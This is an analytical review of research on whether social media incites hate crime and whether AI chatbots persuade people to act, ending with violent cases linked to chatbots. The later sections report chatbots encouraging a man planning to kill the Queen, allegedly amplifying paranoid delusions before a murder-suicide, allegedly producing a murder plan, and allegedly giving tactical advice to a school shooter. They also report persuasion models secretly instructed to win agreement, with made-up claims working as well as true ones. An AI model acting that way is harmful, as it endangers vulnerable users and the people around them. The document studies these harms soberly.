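One dispute concerned how Müller and Schwarz measured ordinary Facebook use. They needed a measure that did not simply track far-right opinion, so they chose activity on the German page of Nutella, which people of all classes and regions eat. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) that the page's 32 million likes came from the whole world. The researchers had located only 21,915 German users, or about five per municipality. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the measure was only meant to give a sense of general Facebook use in Germany.

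A measure based on five users per municipality is noisy, but random noise usually biases an estimate toward zero, so it is a poor explanation for a strong positive result. A greater risk is that people who interact with a brand's page differ from other Facebook users in a way that varies with local hostility to refugees.

Cowen also objected to a chart in which anti-refugee posts and attacks rose and fell together. The largest peak followed the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which could have provoked posts and attacks independently. This criticism of the chart is fair, but it applies less to the main estimate because the weekly constant removes the assaults' average effect across towns, though some towns may have reacted more strongly than others.

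The 50% figure also misled readers because it compares places with different levels of Facebook use, so they could infer little from it about how much violence Facebook caused in the country. Müller and Schwarz had also told the newspaper that the effect accounted for one-tenth of all anti-refugee violence. Cowen argued that the paper should have opened with this attributable share. It matches the share that Yanagizawa-Drott attributed to RTLM, but both estimates are too uncertain for the match to mean anything.

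Other critics distrusted the study because its results were too consistent. According to Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018), the statistician Dean Eckles considered it a warning sign that every robustness check supported the thesis, because good checks should find the conditions under which a result no longer holds. The technology analyst Ben Thompson agreed and added that the outages, the most persuasive evidence, had received no such checks. He also argued that if Facebook radicalizes people by slowly changing their picture of the world, an outage of a few days should make little difference. Cowen concluded that any effect of outages probably arose because people used Facebook to organize, as they might once have used the telephone.

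Müller and Schwarz addressed some of this in later versions. By 2019, their main measure of exposure was local AfD users, and the Nutella measure was an alternative that gave similar results. The 2019 draft also included the tests with false outages. They wrote that they did not claim social media causes crimes "out of thin air", only that it spreads hatred which has other sources. In the abstracts of drafts from 2018 and 2019, they wrote that outages "fully undo" the link between social media and hate crime. By June 2020 they had removed this phrase and instead reported that right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports.

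Cowen's telephone theory remained unresolved. The one piece of evidence against it in the 2019 draft is that Facebook use significantly predicted arson, assault and property damage but not incidents at demonstrations, which need more organizing than graffiti does. But the estimate for demonstrations was positive and imprecise, so the data cannot rule out an effect on those incidents too.

### A founder's classmates

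Outages last for days, and a fall in attacks during one may only mean that some attacks were postponed. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, raise this objection to studies of short-term changes and offer a design that follows cities for years.

Pavel Durov was an undergraduate at Saint Petersburg State University when he launched VKontakte (VK), the Russian counterpart of Facebook, in October 2006. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were his fellow students. They came from all over Russia, and their friends and relatives at home joined early too. By 2011 VK had over 90% of the market, and cities that had sent more students to the university while Durov studied there still had more users than similar cities.

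The instrument is the number of these students from each city. Cities that send many people to a leading university tend to be richer, better educated or closer to Saint Petersburg, and these traits may affect hate crime. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of students from each city who were several years older or younger than Durov. Suppose two cities each sent 20 students in the older group and 20 in the younger one, but one sent 30 in Durov's group and the other sent 10. The difference is probably due to chance in who applied and who got in, but it led people in the first city to start using VK earlier.

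The exclusion restriction is that this accident affected hate crime only through VK. It would fail if the first city had acquired a new connection to Saint Petersburg in exactly those years, such as a recruitment drive that coincided with other changes in the city. Returning graduates could also affect local politics directly, though the older and younger groups would do the same. These objections seem weaker than those to the German outages. However, the instrument changes the use of VK as a whole, including its music, messages, news and political groups, so the estimate is of the platform's effect and not the effect of hateful posts.

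SOVA, a Russian organization that monitors hate crime, supplied data for 2007 to 2015. VK's effect depended on how nationalist a city had been before the network existed, which the researchers measured by the 2003 vote for the xenophobic party Rodina. A 10% increase in VK users led to 21.7% more hate crimes where Rodina had done best, but had no effect where the party had hardly any support. Nazi radio similarly had its strongest effects in towns with a history of antisemitism.

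To find out whether VK also changed people's attitudes, the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 people in 124 cities in 2018. Few people admit to a stranger that they dislike other ethnic groups, so the survey used a list experiment. One group saw a list of harmless statements and reported only how many they agreed with. A second group saw the same list plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, then about 30% of people agree with the extra statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer.

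With this method, a 10% increase in VK users raised the share of people who agreed with the hostile statement by 9.5%. When interviewers asked directly, VK made no significant difference. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the network made more people xenophobic but also more reluctant to say so. They attribute this reluctance to social media pushing people toward both extremes, which increases the number who would condemn an open xenophobe. A study with ordinary survey questions would have missed the change in attitudes.

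The crime results suggest that VK helped people coordinate as well as persuading them. VK had a stronger effect on crimes with several perpetrators, who have to find each other and agree on a plan. If one person in a thousand in a city would join an attack, a network that connects them can raise violence even if it persuades nobody.

### Twitter and a festival in Texas

Müller and Schwarz found a similar accident in the United States. Twitter was about a year old in March 2007, when its founders promoted it at South by Southwest, a festival of music, film and technology in Austin, Texas. Many visitors signed up and kept using Twitter at home, and their counties later had more Twitter users than others. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), Müller and Schwarz counted the festival's followers in each county who had joined Twitter in March 2007, and used this number as an instrument for later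 Twitter use. They controlled for followers of the festival who had joined earlier. These followers probably resembled the March recruits in age, income and taste, but the festival had not brought them to Twitter.

Anti-Muslim hate crimes rose more in counties with more Twitter users, but only after Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in 2015. A one-standard-deviation increase in Twitter use was associated with 32% more hate crimes. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, repeated the calculations and got the same figure, apart from minor rounding differences. This rules out a computing error but doesn't test whether the instrument is valid.

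The exclusion restriction is that March 2007 recruits affect the change in hate crime after 2015 only through Twitter. Counties with many such recruits probably have younger, more educated and more urban populations. If those traits alone raised hate crime, it should already have differed between counties before Trump's campaign, and it did not. But the restriction could still fail if counties with many recruits reacted differently to Trump for reasons unrelated to Twitter, such as having more Muslim residents or more protests.

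Reporting is another weak point. American police forces choose whether to send hate crime figures to the FBI, and a victim who posts about an attack on Twitter may make the police more likely to record it as a hate crime. Twitter use would then raise the count without raising violence. This affects the exclusion restriction even if the festival's visitors were scattered across the country at random.

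The dates also make the 32% hard to interpret. Twitter had existed for nine years without a detectable effect on anti-Muslim crime, so the estimate seems to reflect Twitter combined with a prominent politician's hostility to Muslims. Bursztyn and colleagues read the result as consistent with Trump's posts nudging people who already held anti-Muslim views rather than changing their views.

### A law that removes posts

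Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) changed the content on social networks, whereas outages and early adopters change access to a whole network. The law threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts within 24 hours of a user's report. It took effect in October 2017, and fines applied from January 2018.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, 2024) first checked whether the law changed what people posted. They collected 811,332 tweets that mentioned refugees and scored each with a Google program that estimates what share of readers would find a text offensive. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41 out of 1, and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.8. The average score fell by 19% among users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic, relative to other users, and by 5% among followers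 of the AfD.

The 5% is the safer estimate. When researchers select a group for extreme behaviour in one period, it tends to look less extreme in the next, because some members were only temporarily extreme. This regression to the mean could produce part of the 19% even without the law. Selecting people because they follow a party avoids most of this problem. Both figures cover only tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, so neither separates posts that Twitter deleted from posts that users never wrote.

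For hate crimes, the researchers used the same charities' records, covering 10,080 incidents from 2016 to 2019, and again compared municipalities by how many AfD Facebook users they had. If hateful posts lead to attacks, removing the posts should reduce attacks most where more people had been reading them. Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for each standard deviation of AfD users per resident. In an earlier version of the paper, Schwarz and Jiménez Durán (2022) estimated the fall at 0.8 percentage points and found no matching fall in theft or drug offences, so crime in general had not dropped in these towns.

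The reported 1% fall may understate the effect. The researchers analysed the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of incidents, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. Municipalities averaged only about 0.14 incidents per quarter. At such low numbers, a fall of 0.01 in the transformed value means about one fewer incident in every 90 municipality-quarters, or about 8% of the average. If the reported 1% is the coefficient multiplied by 100, the proportional fall was several times larger.

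The design requires parallel trends, a demanding assumption here because attacks had peaked in early 2016 and were falling steeply when the law took effect. Places with the most attacks had the furthest to fall, so a return to normal could look like an effect of the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that municipalities with many and few AfD users had followed similar trends before October 2017, and that controlling for the number of refugees made no difference. The effect of the September 2017 election is harder to separate from that of the law. The AfD entered the federal parliament, and its supporters may have felt less need for other ways to be heard. Controlling for the party's local vote helps, but its most active online supporters may have responded differently from its voters.

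A second test compared Germany with a synthetic control, a weighted average of 21 other countries, with weights chosen so that its hate crime rate before the law resembled Germany's. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this average. The comparison covers crimes against all groups and would capture an effect even if it was equal in every municipality. But the countries define and record hate crime differently, and the German series counts only violent offences.

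The law is a better test of the effect of content than an outage, because visits to the regulated platforms did not fall after it came into force. The number of users rose by about 8% relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia and to the same platforms in other countries. The drop in attacks therefore cannot be explained by people leaving social media and spending their time differently. The exclusion restriction could still fail if the law also deterred potential attackers directly, for example by making them think the authorities had begun to watch the far right more closely.

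A change in content also does not have to mean a change in persuasion. Jiménez Durán and colleagues read the descriptions of all the incidents and found that the fall was twice as large for attacks with several perpetrators as for attacks by one person. A large household survey showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees between 2016 and 2018. Some of the deleted posts seem to have helped people plan together. Cowen's explanation for the outages thus gained support from two of the researchers he had criticized, and it is consistent with the Russian results on group crimes.

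The survey is not conclusive about attitudes. It asked direct questions, which in Russia missed a change that the list experiment detected. It also covered ordinary users, and the few people who attack refugees could have changed their attitudes without shifting the average. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025), two of the researchers suggest using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. If the law worked mainly by disrupting plans, softening a post might prevent little violence if the post still gave a time and place.

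### Experiments on the platforms

Researchers can also assign people at random to use a platform differently, which removes the doubts about instruments and parallel trends. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and left people slightly happier, less informed about the news and less polarized in their views on policy.

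Before the 2020 presidential election, academics working with Facebook's owner, Meta, ran larger experiments. One showed users the newest posts first instead of posts chosen by the algorithm. Another, with 23,377 users, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Both changed what people saw, but neither had a measurable effect on polarization. A third experiment asked some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, which had little effect on their political attitudes.

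None of these experiments measured violence, and all were far too small to detect an effect on something so rare. They also changed individuals' feeds while those of their friends and neighbours stayed the same. If social media causes violence by helping groups form, changing one member's feed may do little, whereas having more VK users in a city makes it easier for potential members to find each other. This is a reason to expect weaker effects from experiments on individuals, even if the platform as a whole contributes to violence.

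An experiment in Nigeria used a more relevant sample. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, identified 73,136 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had posted, shared or liked hateful content about Nigerian ethnic groups at least twice. They sorted the users into 4,253 clusters of accounts that often mentioned one another and assigned treatment at random by cluster, with some individual exceptions. For 20 weeks, treated users were eligible to receive advertisements with a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities spoke against hate.

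Only 45.8% of users assigned to treatment received a video advertisement. The campaign reduced hateful posts by 2.5% among everyone assigned to treatment, compared with everyone in the control group. Using assignment as an instrument for receiving the advertisement gives a reduction of 5.5% among people who received it. The exclusion restriction is easy to defend because users did not know their assignment, and it could hardly affect them except through the advertisements. About three-quarters of the reduction persisted over the next four months.

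The videos may have made people less active instead of less hateful. Treated users' posts of all kinds fell by 4.6%, more than their hateful posts did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The campaign may have worked partly by reducing the time people spent posting, much as a film can keep men out of bars.

Jahani and colleagues also found spillovers. They followed 400 accounts outside the study whose posts participants had often shared. When more of an account's audience was in the treated group, its hateful posts received fewer shares, including from people who had never been eligible for the video. The researchers think X's algorithm made these accounts less prominent once treated users stopped sharing their posts. The effect may therefore have spread through software between people who had no contact, whereas radio listeners pass on rumours in person.

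The reduction was not significant among participants with an above-average share of hateful posts before the campaign. It was clear among the less hateful participants, who may also have been less likely to attack anyone. Nigeria has serious ethnic violence, but the researchers counted posts and did not track what participants did offline.

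## Experiments on AI persuasion, from attitudes to actions, 2023 to 2026

The Nigerian campaign showed every user the same celebrity video, whereas a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write a new argument for each reader and answer objections. Researchers first tested whether LLM-written text could persuade people. In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that AI-written messages shifted opinions even on divisive policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. Carrasco-Farré (2024) could already start from the premise that LLMs were as persuasive as human writers. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, he compared the vocabulary, grammar and moral language of LLM and human arguments from an experiment with 1,251 participants.

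Most of these early studies asked people what they thought or what they intended to do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, warns that hypothetical intentions can be unreliable predictors of real actions. In one set of experiments it covers, messages tailored to people's psychological profiles sometimes made them willing to pay or donate more, but these effects were smaller and less consistent than those on how persuasive people found the messages.

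### From messages to conversations

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested conversations instead of single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analysed about 91,000 conversations in which 19 models argued about politics. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

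In the American experiment, Lin's team had over 2,300 people rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100 and then talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot that agreed with the participant had little effect, but Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him. That shift is larger than campaign advertisements usually achieve. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

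Both teams concluded that the models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or statements that looked like facts. The *Science* team compared eight strategies and found that telling the model to give as much information as possible was the most effective. Argyle's commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that each checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of attitude change, and that Lin's chatbots became much less persuasive when they had to argue without factual claims.

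An information prompt does not make every model more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt in an experiment with 12,988 people. It made little difference to three of the four models and reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

Personal data added less persuasive power than many people had feared. *Levers* tested three ways of using it: giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training the model on such data along with age, gender and party, and training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. All the gains were small compared with those from larger models and from training for persuasion. These tests measured only what the extra data adds to a conversation that already adapts, since even a model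 that knows nothing about a user at the start can answer that user's objections. They do not show that a fixed text would persuade as well as a chatbot.

### Better than experts, for a while

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots added 20 points to support for letting illegal immigrants pay cheaper in-state college tuition, and the video added 13.5. But the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words across seven turns, so its advantage may come partly from holding people's attention for longer.

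Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made a fairer comparison by having humans and AI argue in the same chat window. In 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI by about 14. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims in the AI's conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

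Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again:

| Effect | Right after the conversation | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI on attitudes, compared with a neutral chat | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans on attitudes, compared with a neutral chat | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not significant) |
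| AI on donations, compared with canvassers | 14.7 points | 1.4 points (not significant) |

The follow-up came 5 to 10 months after the conversation for attitudes and about four and a half months after it for donations. The donation figures are percentages of a £1 bonus that participants could keep or give to Save the Children. Some effect on attitudes lasted until the follow-up, which suggests that participants were not simply giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But one conversation seems to have little lasting effect. If an attack takes weeks to prepare, the effect has time to fade, unless the person keeps talking to the chatbot.

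### Petitions with a real name on them

The most direct evidence on actions comes from two experiments Hackenburg and colleagues reported in April 2026 in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a model secretly instructed to get them to sign. The control group talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

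Everyone could then sign the petition. Those who were willing had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. It also led participants to give the organization an extra 4.9% of their study bonus, about 8 pence on average. At the end, participants could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, and the treated group was 11.3 points more likely to keep it with the original organization. To measure effort, the experiment let participants earn money for the cause by clicking the screen up to 100 times. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but this result depended on a single petition about child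 poverty.

The second experiment, run in March 2026 with 9,950 participants, compared eight strategies. On average, they raised signing by 19.7 points. The most effective strategy, which gave the model descriptions of all the others and let it choose, raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

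The first experiment had also found different effects on attitudes and actions. Prompts that told the model to give facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but both kinds of prompt had nearly the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points). In conditions where participants said they had learned more, their attitudes changed more (r = 0.87), but they were not more likely to sign (r = −0.15).

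### How much a correlation of 0.05 can show

The main finding is that effects on attitudes and effects on signing were uncorrelated, with r = 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. The researchers calculated the average effect on support and on signing for each condition, then correlated those pairs of averages rather than data from individual participants. The first experiment had 15 pairs, from five models combined with three kinds of persuasive conversation, and the second had eight, one for each strategy.

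The correlation is very imprecise because it rests on so few data points. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Noise in the estimates would also push the correlation toward zero. With about 1,000 people in each condition of the second experiment, each signing rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, while the effects of the eight strategies all lay within 7.5 points of one another.

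The results for factual information are therefore better evidence of a gap between attitudes and actions than the correlation is. They compare large groups, and the pattern appeared in both experiments. They show that the best way to change opinions need not be the best way to get signatures, though opinions may still affect whether people sign.

A correlation across conditions also doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to answering this by dividing participants by their prior views. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. The model seems to have persuaded the first group and mobilized the second. The researchers did not commit to this analysis in advance, but a check suggested that the pattern did not arise merely because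 supporters had no room to move higher on the attitude scale.

If violence worked the same way, the main concern would be people who already approve of it but have not acted. An experiment that measured average approval in the general public could find no change even if an AI pushed a few of these people into an attack. It could also find a large change among people who would never hurt anyone. The older studies of Nazi radio and VKontakte give some support to this reading, since both had their strongest effects where hostility was already common.

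But signing a petition takes a few seconds and leads to some unwanted email, and most people regard it as respectable. An attacker may lose their freedom or life, and has to overcome fear and the ordinary reluctance to hurt someone. Some supporters of tree protection may not have signed only because nobody had asked them, but that is rarely why people who think violence is justified remain peaceful. The gain of 12.8 or 19.7 points therefore can't be used to estimate how many sympathizers a chatbot could turn into attackers, and the experiments included no illegal, dangerous or even embarrassing actions.

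The models in these experiments also had instructions to persuade, so the results show what happens when somebody sets up a chatbot for that purpose, not when a user raises a grievance with an ordinary assistant.

### AI arguments and willingness to fight

One paper, first circulated as *LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings*, has measured something closer to violence. Hendricks and colleagues conducted two studies with a total of 951 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants who saw a political position as a matter of welfare, rights or fairness were more likely to hold it as a sacred value, an absolute moral obligation they would not trade for anything else, and to express extreme attitudes in its defence.

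The researchers also had an LLM write short arguments for political positions. Arguments that appealed to individual rights and fairness increased people's stated willingness to fight and die for the position and to justify violence in its defence. The abstract reports only the direction of these changes, so it can't be used to compare their size with that of the effects on votes or petitions.

Appeals to rights and fairness are ordinary political language, so a filter that screens for threats or praise of violence would probably let them through. Human campaigners have also made such appeals for centuries. The finding is evidence about a kind of argument that LLMs can produce cheaply, but it doesn't establish that an LLM makes the argument more dangerous than a person would.

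Hendricks and colleagues propose that the arguments worked partly by making the position seem absolute. This is plausible, but harder to establish than the effect itself. Random assignment can show that an argument made people more likely to see the position as absolute and more willing to fight, but not that the first change caused the second. An argument that makes people angry could cause both changes separately.

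### What people mean when they endorse violence

Willingness to fight is self-reported, and far more people say they would use violence than actually do. If, for example, 1% of adults say they would use violence for a political cause and one adult in 100,000 commits a political attack in a given year, then for every attacker, 1,000 people say they would use violence.

Part of the gap comes from vague questions. Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues (2025) describe, in *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, a survey that has asked a panel of Americans since 2022 whether violence is justified to advance any of 17 political objectives, and whether they would take part themselves. One objective is to preserve "the American way of life I believe in". *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* acknowledges that the question does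 not specify the circumstances, and that many more people might say yes if they imagined a foreign army attacking the country. The survey records a yes the same way whether the respondent was thinking of an invasion or of a local politician.

Support for violence differs when survey questions are more specific. *Mind the Gap*, an experiment on partisan bias, described particular acts of violence and varied the victim's party and the provocation. Both Democrats and Republicans considered the same act more justified when the victim belonged to the other party and when the provocation was severe. The study found more support than some earlier research, probably because it asked about a beating that followed a provocation, while the earlier research asked about unprovoked or lethal violence.

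Careless answers inflate the figures further, especially when the true number is small. If one person in 1,000 is really willing to attack, and 2% of respondents tick yes or no at random, the random answers alone add a "yes" from 1% of the sample. About nine out of ten apparent supporters of violence would then be people who answered at random.

*Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* stresses that respondents who support violence or are willing to commit it will not necessarily do so. Even someone who answers sincerely may lack a weapon or an opportunity, fear prison, or calm down. But the report maintains that attitudes and behaviour are associated, so the answers provide some information about risk.

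In an experiment, these problems distort the level of support more than the difference between groups, because random assignment puts about the same number of careless or confused people in each group. An argument could still change what people are prepared to say without changing what they are prepared to do. Someone who has just read a case for defending a right at any cost may feel that a fierce answer is now appropriate. In Russia, VKontakte had the opposite effect, making people more hostile but less willing to admit it to an interviewer. Stated willingness can therefore change either more or less than real willingness, and researchers who record only answers can't tell which has happened.

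Stated support for political violence in the United States fell between 2022 and 2023, and *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports another fall before the 2026 midterm elections. Chatbots became part of daily life over the same years, so this is some evidence against their having a very large effect on public opinion, but many other things changed too. Average support could also fall while a few people commit more violence. Within four months of the 2025 survey, a gunman had shot two Minnesota legislators and their spouses, and another had murdered the activist Charlie Kirk.

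### Chatbots and hostile users on Reddit

Few experiments have tracked what people do after they talk with a chatbot. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, run with the moderators of seven large communities on the discussion site Reddit between August 2023 and April 2024. When moderators removed a comment and an automated classifier also rated it as toxic, the researchers invited its author to talk with a chatbot about how people act online. The 893 people who agreed, none of whom were paid, were randomly assigned either to a chatbot or to a control group that was not contacted again.

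The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some told stories to show why the comment was inappropriate, some appealed to the community's rules, and a later version asked open questions about online behaviour. A sizable minority of users responded thoughtfully. When users replied to the later version, 34% of the conversations contained some self-reflection and 11% contained hostility. Some users described loneliness or a rough upbringing, and several said they would try to do better.

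Foote and colleagues found that, over the following month, these users did not differ significantly from the control group in the average toxicity of their comments, the share of their comments that were toxic, further removals by moderators, suspensions or general activity. Users whose conversations were reflective did not improve more than those whose conversations were hostile.

This is a reason not to assume that a good conversation changes conduct, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. For comparison, it took 73,136 users to detect the 2.5% reduction in hateful posts from the Nigerian video campaign. Some people assigned to a chatbot never answered its first message, which dilutes any effect on those who did. The median user sent three messages, and the models were much weaker than those in the petition experiments.

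The study also tested whether AI could make people less aggressive. A failure to restrain users is little evidence about whether a chatbot could incite them, since people may find it easier to indulge a habit than to give it up. Users who had been more toxic before the experiment, and so had more room to change, were much more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. This secondary result may be relevant to both restraint and incitement.

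### The captive audience

Nearly all the large effects come from people who were paid to talk with an AI. Outside a study, many of them would never have started the conversation, and those who did could have left at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this objection to their own petition results, saying such engagement may be hard to achieve at scale outside a paid survey. Nature Asia (2025) makes a similar point about the election experiments, whose participants also knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them.

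In the Reddit experiment, where exposure was voluntary, about 12% of the people invited accepted. The rate was about 20% (396 of 1,995) when the invitation mentioned the removed comment and about 9% (497 of 5,398) when it proposed a more general talk about behaviour on Reddit. If 12% also accepted an invitation to discuss a petition, and they reacted as the paid participants did, an effect of 12.8 points on signing would shrink to about 1.5 points among everyone invited. The real figure could be higher or lower, since people who accept may be unusually open to the subject or may already have signed.

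The debater study reaches a similar conclusion from research on digital media in general. Pieces of content differ far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are each time, so someone trying to influence a population may gain more by reaching more people than by improving the argument. AI makes arguments easier to write but does not by itself get more people to read them.

This objection is strongest against campaigns that have to draw people into a conversation, and much weaker against chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some bring up politics or their own grievances unprompted. However, these chatbots usually have no instructions to persuade them.

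Paid experiments may understate the exposure of the heaviest users. The median conversation in the debater study lasted 14 minutes, and the petition conversations lasted about half as long. A person who talks to the same chatbot for hours a day over several months gets more exposure than any persuasion experiment has given. Effects might accumulate with repetition, or the person might stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. They measured how effects decayed after a single conversation, which doesn't show what repeated conversations would do.

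## Violent cases linked to chatbots, 2021 to 2026

Some people who planned or carried out attacks had talked with a chatbot for far longer than anyone in a persuasion experiment. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He had used the app for just over three weeks, so he averaged about 200 messages a day.

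A chatbot may encourage an intention that someone already has, reinforce a delusion, or give practical help. Only the first two resemble persuasion, because they act on what a person believes or wants. In most known cases, the attack is well established but the chatbot's contribution is only alleged.

### Encouragement: Windsor Castle

Chail's case is the best documented, because a judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence and set out the chronology in public. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) records that Chail said he had formed the plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. In September he searched online for the royal family's Christmas arrangements. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, on 2 December. Chail later said he had exaggerated how long he had been planning,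 but the date of the purchase doesn't depend on his word, so the chatbot did not give him the idea.

The chatbot may still have affected what he did next. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. But when he had told it on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered these words in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of them. If so, the chatbot helped to stop an attack it had also encouraged. But he had an obvious interest in presenting his surrender as a change of heart.

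One psychiatrist thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Chail had heard voices since childhood, and he came to believe that one of them and the chatbot were the same person. This makes it hard to separate the chatbot's influence from that of his illness. He pleaded guilty to three offences and received a nine-year sentence.

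### Delusion: Connecticut and North Carolina

In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself after discussing his paranoid beliefs with ChatGPT. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the case in its public monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025), says ChatGPT affirmed and amplified these beliefs and so contributed indirectly to the deaths. But this assessment is labelled as written by an AI system, so it is not an investigator's finding.

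ChatGPT's agreement with Soelberg would not by itself show that it made him more dangerous, because people with delusions can find confirmation almost anywhere. Chail, for example, heard messages in radio static. But an effect is plausible because a chatbot, unlike static, can respond to a person's particular belief and add to it.

In a North Carolina lawsuit, a man claims that ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the complaint alleges that the chatbot first fuelled her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him. If these allegations are true, a study of the chatbot's effect on beliefs would miss its help with planning the murder.

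### Practical help: Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but that she opened another and kept using the chatbot.

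PERF's *A few recent stories about technology, high-profile incidents in the news* (2026), a newsletter from an American policing organization, relays a *Wall Street Journal* account of how OpenAI handled Van Rootselaar's messages to ChatGPT. Over several days that June, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence, and an automated system flagged the messages. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that human reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting police. The company has since said that its new rules would have required a referral.

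The chatbot's part in the attack is less clear. AsiaOne reports that, according to authorities, she plotted it for months using ChatGPT. A court ruling on the chat logs withholds conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance", which suggests some practical help, but nobody has publicly established whether she used it. The judge also called ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems a central issue in the lawsuits, so whether ChatGPT encouraged her may also be in dispute.

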